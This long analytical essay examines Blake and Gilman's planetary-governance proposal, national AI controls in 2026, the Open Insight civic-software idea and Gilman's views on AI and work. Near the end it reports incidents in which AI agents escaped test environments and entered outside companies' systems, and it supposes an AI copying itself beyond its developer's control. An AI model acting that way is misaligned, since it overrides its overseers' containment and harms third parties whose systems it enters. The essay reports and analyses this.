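Blake and Gilman admit in Aeon that "we do not have a map for how to get there". They expect a disaster to make their ideas look necessary, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the UN. The environmental writer Alex Trembath fears that their book is missing a step, like the gnomes' business plan in a *South Park* joke that Gilman himself likes to use. The plan's first step is to collect underpants and its third is profit, with a question mark in between. COVID-19 gives Trembath some support, since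 it officially killed nearly seven million people and governments still would not give the WHO the authority that Blake and Gilman think it needs.

Accountability is a separate problem, since a body strong enough to enforce its rules could also misuse them. The authors call their plan an "unapologetic call for empowering technocracy". Trembath, in City Journal, recalls Gilman saying at a 2017 conference, "We don't need better publics. We need better elites." Selchow observes that the plan depends on scientific knowledge being precise enough for planetary bodies to know what limits to set.

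Gilman gives a good example of how hard this is. Early in the pandemic, he told Long Now, people thought they should wash their hands and wear gloves, and then learned that the virus spread mainly through the air. Politicians had to decide about schools and masks before the science was settled, and many people lost trust when the advice changed. He concludes that decisions should be open to revision. But a planetary agency would face the same uncertainty with much less public trust, and voters would have no obvious way to remove its leaders.

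Gardels, who is sympathetic to the plan, thinks people would have to share a worldview before they could accept such an authority. He concedes that this is a "tall order", because climate and pandemics are among the subjects on which people disagree most passionately. He finds some hope in the American Progressive Era, around 1900, when states gave power to expert commissions and also let citizens vote directly on laws and recall officials. The comparison gives some reason to think that expert authority and elections can work together, but less reason to think they could do so on a planetary scale, because those reformers already had state governments with courts, taxes and police.

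Planetary subsidiarity also leaves open who decides which level is right. Dalby warned that local control can serve "local tyrannies", or property developers who want to build on a wetland that migrating birds need. Blake and Gilman answered that a local institution's failure to govern effectively would justify moving its authority to a higher level. They did not say who would judge whether it had failed, and a developer, a mayor and an ornithologist would probably disagree about the wetland.

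Part of the trouble is that "subsidiarity" covers several theories. In a 1998 survey, the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal found Catholic, economic and confederal versions, among others, which allocate powers differently. Judging which institution manages a task effectively also requires knowing what the task is for. Blake and Gilman do name a goal, habitability, which makes their version more definite than most, but they still need someone to settle disputes over who should do what. The European Union, which wrote subsidiarity into the Maastricht Treaty, has a court that can hear such disputes, but its members agreed to that court before they had to obey it.

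### What Gilman has said about governing AI

Blake and Gilman make the most direct proposal in their 2021 Noema essay, which calls for binding institutions on climate, health and biodiversity, and for "a wholly new planetary institution to deal with tech-related risks". They add that new technologies, "particularly artificial intelligence, might also reach a point beyond human control." They do not describe the new institution's powers.

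By 2024 they were more tentative. Their list of planetary challenges in the book's introduction ends with "maybe even" emerging technologies that could remake the planet, "like bioengineering and artificial intelligence". In the Long Now interview that year, Gilman predicted that many kinds of machine intelligence would interact with one another, with people and with animals. He said that how this would play out in governance was "really pretty unimaginable right now". He was more specific about AI as a tool, and described sensors in the forests of the Sierra Nevada that detect signs of ecological stress.

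In their February 2025 reply to the H-Diplo reviewers, Blake and Gilman conceded that they could have said more about digital platforms. They were "somewhat skeptical" that decentralized institutions without a territory could exercise real authority. This suggests that they would not leave AI to a network of companies or users, but not which territorial body they would choose.

### Is AI planetary?

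AI looks global rather than planetary by Gilman's usual definition. Companies build models on purpose, sell access to them and move them across borders for profit, as they do with other goods and services. But his list of planetary problems also includes space junk and ocean plastic, which people made too. As with viruses, nobody controls where these go after their release.

Gilman has not drawn the line himself, so the following is an inference from that list. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is closer to a global product, because the developer can withdraw it. A model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download is closer to plastic in the sea. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and kept copying itself would be even closer to the plastic.

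AI governance could be divided among the three levels on the same basis. A planetary body might set limits on models that help people make pathogens or attack power grids. National states would handle lost jobs and the distribution of profits, and cities would decide how to use AI in their own schools and offices. However, Blake and Gilman want one narrow institution for each problem, and AI contributes to many problems at once. If someone used a model to design a virus, the pandemic agency and the technology agency would both have a claim to act.

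The test of effectiveness also gives a different result for AI than for carbon. Every country emits carbon, so no country can cap the total alone. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they depend on large data centers located within national borders. For now, a national state that controls those companies might be the smallest institution that can govern AI effectively.

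### National control in 2026

The US government has tried to control the release of AI models. In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Leicht describes how it asked OpenAI to delay a series of models and stopped Anthropic from widening access to one of its own. When officials felt left out of a decision about Anthropic's Fable 5, they imposed export controls that took the model off the market altogether. They accepted its release only after long negotiations over the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. An executive order on AI and cybersecurity has since given the National Security Agency the job of defining which models concern national security.

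American states have also acted, mostly by requiring information and outside checks. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

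These actions count against the idea that national states are helpless before AI. One government removed a leading model from the market, while no government has managed to remove a virus from circulation. The actions are weaker evidence that national control is enough. Leicht expects dangerous abilities to spread to models that people can download and run on ordinary computers, and users can train the safeguards out of such models. The leading models of this kind are Chinese, so American export controls on Anthropic do not affect them. The case for a planetary body therefore gets stronger as capable models spread, but their spread would also leave such a body less to control.

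AI diplomacy has stayed within the system that Blake and Gilman want to replace. In September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Common Dreams describes two wider efforts from the same year, a declaration on human-centered AI from a summit in New Delhi and a proposal by President Xi Jinping for an international framework. None of these set up an authority that could overrule a government. Dalby recalls an earlier attempt, the Baruch Plan of the 1940s, which would have put nuclear technology under international control but failed because of the rivalry between Washington and Moscow.

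In 2021 Blake and Gilman predicted that some national leaders would be relieved to hand off issues they could not handle. Leicht reports a similar attitude in Washington, where some officials do not want to deal with every strange new AI risk. But they are looking to a self-regulatory organization and private evaluators within the United States.

Like them, Leicht wants to spread authority around, but for different reasons. In the essay, Leicht treats state control of AI as more or less inevitable and worries that intelligence agencies will end up with all of it. Leicht proposes keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a law in Congress soon, and building up outside evaluators who are better at testing models than the government is. These measures could all happen within one country, and would do little for people elsewhere, who could lose access to a model, or suffer an attack by one,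 without any say in how Washington regulates it.

A proposal in The Lancet Planetary Health to govern AI as a global commons, a resource that belongs to no single state or company, is relevant to those people. The term describes AI poorly today because, unlike the atmosphere, the leading models have owners who can shut others out. Making AI a commons would require the United States and China to share something that both treat as a strategic advantage.

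Leicht's argument also raises a problem for any planetary AI agency. Whoever controls advanced chips and the best models can use them to monitor everyone else's AI development and so stay in control. Leicht has the American government in mind, which at least has courts, Congress and foreign rivals to restrain it. A planetary agency with the same power might be able to enforce its rules without guns, but it would have no rivals, and Blake and Gilman have not yet said who could dismiss its directors.

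## Open Insight and Gilman's views on what AI will do

Planetary subsidiarity would give cities more decisions to make, and Gilman has also proposed software to help them. *Tomorrow's Democracy Is Open Source*, which he wrote with Ben Cerveny, describes Open Insight, a set of tools that would use AI to inform residents about their city council and the council about its residents. Noema's author page dates the essay to September 12, 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Cerveny is president and co-founder of the Foundation for Public Code, a nonprofit in the Netherlands that helps governments build open software together.

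### What councils don't know

The essay begins with a remark often credited to Oscar Wilde, that the trouble with socialism is that it takes too many evenings. Keeping up with zoning rules or utility regulation takes a lot of time, and one person's vote almost never changes a result. The political scientist Samuel Popkin concluded in 1991 that it is rational for voters to know little about policy and rely on shortcuts, such as noticing that Bill Clinton liked McDonald's.

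Gilman and Cerveny say that politicians are ignorant too. The two are most concerned with cities of 50,000 to 500,000 people, where councilmembers have too many constituents to meet and usually no money for polls. In Santa Monica, California, each councilmember represents about 13,000 people and earns roughly $21,000 a year. Councilmembers in cities of this size judge opinion by who complains at meetings, although everyone knows those people are unrepresentative.

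### One ordinance through Open Insight

Suppose a city has acquired land and the council has to vote on what to do with it. Open Insight would first assemble the background. Machine-learning software would link each debate and vote in the council's published minutes to the passage of city law that it changed, much as programmers can trace a line of code to the edit that introduced it. A resident could look up how the site had been used, what the press had reported about proposals for it, and what nearby cities had done with similar land. City staff would probably choose this material, perhaps with help from a language model.

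The resident would then open a mobile app, see how their councilmember had voted on earlier ordinances, and register a view on this one. The councilmember would see users' combined views on a dashboard, without names. Gilman and Cerveny leave open whether the dashboard should also show users' age and other characteristics. A politician needs that information to tell whether the app's users resemble the city's population, but detailed data could reveal who said what.

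Later, the app might learn enough from a resident's past choices to create a "personal political avatar", a constantly updated model of their political preferences. The avatar would predict the resident's opinion of the land proposal and explain the prediction. A resident who disagreed could register the opposite view, and the avatar would adjust. As its predictions improved, the resident would have less to do.

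### When people drop out of lawmaking

Gilman and Cerveny then imagine that everyone in the city adopts the app, that residents come to trust their avatars enough to approve every recommendation automatically, and that politicians come to trust the results enough to always follow them. The council would propose laws, the avatars would vote, and the city would carry out whatever passed. Gilman and Cerveny call this "an automated form of direct democracy". It would respond closely to what people want, but no person would be making the decisions.

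Policymakers and city staff would still have a great deal of power. Gilman and Cerveny write that policymakers would "merely propose laws", but whoever proposes the laws decides which options the avatars consider and how to word them. City staff would choose the background material. These choices would matter more than they do now, because residents would have stopped checking them. Gilman later criticized Silicon Valley's political thinkers for avoiding questions of power. He and Cerveny do ask who would control the code and whether the results should bind politicians, but they neglect the question of who would set the agenda.

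They argue that even people who find this outcome nightmarish should want a public body to build the software. They consider it "next to inevitable" that somebody will build something like it, leaving a choice between a profit-seeking private vendor and a system that everyone owns. They favor public code, which is open-source software run as a public service, with rules for explainability, upkeep and accountability. One precedent is LEOS, a European Commission tool for editing draft legislation online. They also suggest safeguards, such as making residents read about a proposal or listen to both sides before they respond.

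Public code makes sense for a city that has already decided to use such software, because outsiders could look for errors that a vendor might keep secret and the city could change the program without the vendor's permission. The conclusion also suits Cerveny's foundation, though that doesn't make it wrong. But with public ownership, a city would still have to decide whether its council should treat a predicted opinion as a vote. It could adopt the record, the app and the dashboard and still prohibit automatic approval. The safeguards also conflict with the avatar's purpose, since compulsory reading would take up the evenings the avatar was supposed to free.

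The claim of inevitability is about half right. Private companies do sell software for the early stages, but public versions also exist, so cities have a choice about ownership. In Just Now Possible's *Powering Government with Community Voices* (2025), staff at the company Zencity explain how they turn survey answers, social media posts and calls to city helplines into briefings for local governments. StateScoop reports that the technology office of Washington, D.C., built Deliberation.io with research groups at MIT and Stanford, and has used it to ask residents how the city should use and regulate AI.

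Automatic approval is different, because residents and politicians would have to give up decisions they can keep making themselves, and no technical advance forces them to do so. Gilman treats this future as nearly certain, which is odd for a former scenario planner whose job was to make clients doubt the "official future". In February 2022 he had published a Noema piece on how the technology industry uses promises of endless innovation to ward off regulation. Telling people that a technology is coming anyway can have much the same effect.

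### A consultation that a county carried out

The essay says the Berggruen Institute "is prototyping" Open Insight and invites city legislators to help test the tools. There is no public sign of a finished version or of a city that has used one.

Warren County, Kentucky, has since tried something similar to the app and the dashboard. The county, which includes Bowling Green, has about 150,000 people and expects to have 233,000 by 2050. It wanted residents' ideas for a 25-year plan. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, the county's website was open from February 14 to March 17, 2025. People posted suggestions and voted on each other's through Polis, an open-source program for large online discussions. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, then used Google's Gemini model to sort the suggestions into 12 topics and about 70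 subtopics and measure agreement on each.

County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* reports 7,890 participants, 3,940 ideas and more than a million votes, all anonymous. Fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's meetings. In *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, homeowner Laura Torres told Woodruff and Carlson that people could respond before work or on a break. This supports Gilman and Cerveny's view that many people stay away because participating takes too much time.

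The 7,890 participants were still only about 5% of the county's population. Press accounts describe the turnout as a tenth of Bowling Green's residents, but the site was open to the whole county. To reach even that many people, volunteers recruited at soup kitchens, at flea markets and in the line at the motor vehicle office, and organizers took library iPads to areas with less internet access. Gilman and Cerveny's automated democracy needs universal adoption, which seems a very long way off.

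More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80% of the people who voted on them. That is encouraging, but people judged each idea separately, so they could support both more parks and more housing without choosing between them, as a council must. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago had the same problem with AI agents in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). They first had agents write general policy statements on behalf of simulated people, and the agents agreed at the first opportunity. The researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget to get real disagreement.

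In Warren County, people decided at every step how to use the votes. Eight volunteer groups reviewed the results, combined them with their own ideas and made recommendations, which Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reduces to nine priorities. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) calls this document the basis for a new comprehensive plan. It is hard to tell how much the votes changed. The county had already held many planning sessions about its riverfront, and the results mainly encouraged it to continue. The votes had a clearer effect on one detail, an outdoor amphitheater the county is now considering.

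The project was also partly public and partly private. The voting software was open source, but the analysis ran on Google's model, and Jigsaw had approached the county with the idea. A city that owned all the code for an app like Open Insight could still depend on a company's model to interpret what its residents wrote.

A smaller experiment tested something like Open Insight's record of past decisions. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that finds public comments from council meetings and summarizes them with citations. After 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used it, the share who felt that their voice was heard in local government rose from 28% to 46%. Their belief that speakers influence the council hardly changed. Gilman and Cerveny blame much political anger on the sense that governments don't respond to people. The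 experiment suggests that software can make people feel better represented, but that the council still has to convince them it is listening.

### Experiments with political avatars

In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", an idea close to the political avatar. Software agents would help citizens take part in decisions on individual policies, so that they don't have to choose a candidate's whole program. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a test of this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 people chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programs. The researchers trained language models on half of these people, then used them to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning.

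The most accurate model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without degrees. An avatar with this record would misrepresent its owner on nearly one choice in four, and more often for some groups than others. But these models were older and were predicting strangers' choices. Open Insight's avatar would learn from a person's own past decisions, so it would probably do better.

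The Brazilian data also suggest that the models could be used more modestly, to estimate a whole group's opinions from a sample. Using the choices of only 5% of participants, the researchers could account for about 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity with the whole group. Adding the models' predictions for other participants raised this to about 75%. A Santa Monica councilmember lacks this kind of estimate, and residents would not have to hand over their votes to provide it.

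Anthis and colleagues tested representation by AI more directly, with newer models. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget for AI safety and compared different ways of taking part. Participants rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10 when an AI agent interviewed them and then argued for them with other agents. The rating was 7.6 when they argued for themselves against four AI agents, and 6.1 when a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Participants thought having an agent was about as fair as speaking for themselves, but most still preferred to speak for themselves, whereas Gilman and Cerveny's scenario requires nearly everyone to be content to stop doing so.

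The researchers also ran almost 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people. An agent got more of what its person wanted if that person had told it to write longer messages or to cooperate less, and the choice of AI model also affected the outcome. Open Insight's avatars would vote rather than argue, so being talkative would give them no advantage. But a city that used them would also lose the discussions in which people change their minds. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace people.

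### The judgment economy

Gilman discussed AI again in the spring of 2026, in an essay on careers and an interview about the essay with Matthew Sheffield of Flux. He told Sheffield that people who dismiss language models as parrots may be right "on one level", but that the models are more than good enough for many purposes. He uses them for research and checks what they produce, as he would check a human assistant's work.

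In *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, Gilman expects AI to take over most of what people do at a keyboard. He relies on a standard point in economics, that when one ingredient of a product becomes cheap, the ingredients that go with it become more valuable. A 2018 Berkeley study found that truck drivers also secure cargo, deal with broken engines and negotiate with warehouse managers, so automating the driving would not automate the whole job. Similarly, a lawyer whose software drafts the contracts still has to work out how much risk a client will accept. Gilman calls the result the "judgment economy", which rewards people who can persuade others, choose well among many AI outputs and connect ideas from different fields. He thinks a broad education is the best preparation for it.

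Judgment could become more valuable while fewer people earn a living from it. If one lawyer with AI can do the work of five, the firm may keep only the one with the best judgment. Gilman recognizes part of this problem. Junior employees learn judgment by watching senior ones, and companies are likely to cut the junior jobs first, so he asks whether society is "eating our own seed corn". He also repeats Gardels's question of who will own the robots, and warns that enriching a few owners while impoverishing millions would lead to "political revolt or worse". He and Cerveny had proposed public code as the answer for civic software, but he offers no similar answer for the economy.

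### Lost skills and effects at scale

In the Flux interview, Gilman compares language models to a prosthesis, which extends an ability but can weaken the one a person already had. He used to form a mental map of each new city he moved to, and he doubts he could do it as well now that he has a map on his phone. But London taxi drivers typically spent two or three years memorizing the streets, and he is glad that mapping apps have made this unnecessary. He is warier of relying on AI for legal work, where mistakes can be very expensive.

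Gilman does not apply the comparison to political avatars, though it fits them well, since people who rely on avatars could lose the ability to form political opinions. In 2023 he and Cerveny worried that users might rely too much on the app's recommendations, and by 2026 he was telling workers to cultivate judgment. The same advice would seem to apply to citizens. An experiment by Anthis and colleagues offers slight evidence of the danger. People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The gap is small, and one session cannot show whether a skill decays over the years.

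Gilman also told Sheffield that the first uses of a technology are a poor guide to what will happen once everybody has it. Airbnb began as a cheap way to stay with people while traveling. As it grew, owners in popular city centers took apartments off the long-term market because short stays paid better. The same caution should apply to a trial of Open Insight. Few people would bother to manipulate an app that gives a councilmember extra advice, but a developer would have good reason to manipulate one that decides what happens to city land. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis also examines how people can word their comments to steer an AI system's summary of a debate.

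### The missing world model

Gilman's main claim about the limits of language models is that they lack a "world model", an understanding of the wider situation that their text describes. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who connects this to their lack of a body. He says models can write coherent but false passages because they cannot check them against the world. But in the careers essay he repeatedly adds "(yet)" to statements about what AI cannot do, and he admits at the end that the technology may overtake them.

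By November 2026 some of those limits looked weaker. Gilman had told Sheffield that creativity often means carrying an idea from one field to another, and that a person still had to think of asking a model to do it. In one of Anthis and colleagues' experiments, agents discussing how to govern large groups of AI agents borrowed the idea of whistleblower protection from human workplaces. The researchers had chosen the topic, but the agents made the connection. Gilman also counts persuasion among the skills that will keep people employed. The participants who changed their budgets by 15 points had talked only to AI agents, although some may have changed their minds just by thinking about the subject longer.

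The claim about world models is harder to check. Anthis and colleagues mention numerous incidents in which groups of AI agents escaped from test environments and got into outside companies' systems. Such incidents are evidence of what the agents could do, but not of how well they understood their situation. If an agent mistook a real company's network for part of its test, it would be making the kind of error Gilman expects from a system without a world model, and it could still do a lot of damage. Gilman treats the missing world model mainly as a reason people will keep their jobs, but it may also be a reason to worry about what capable systems will do by mistake.

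Gilman has said little about AI's largest risks. He told Sheffield that he did not expect AI's "doomer or boomer crowd" to apologize "when we achieve neither doom nor cornucopian plenitude". The interview and the careers essay do not discuss extinction, effective altruism or longtermism (the view that the far future should dominate moral priorities).
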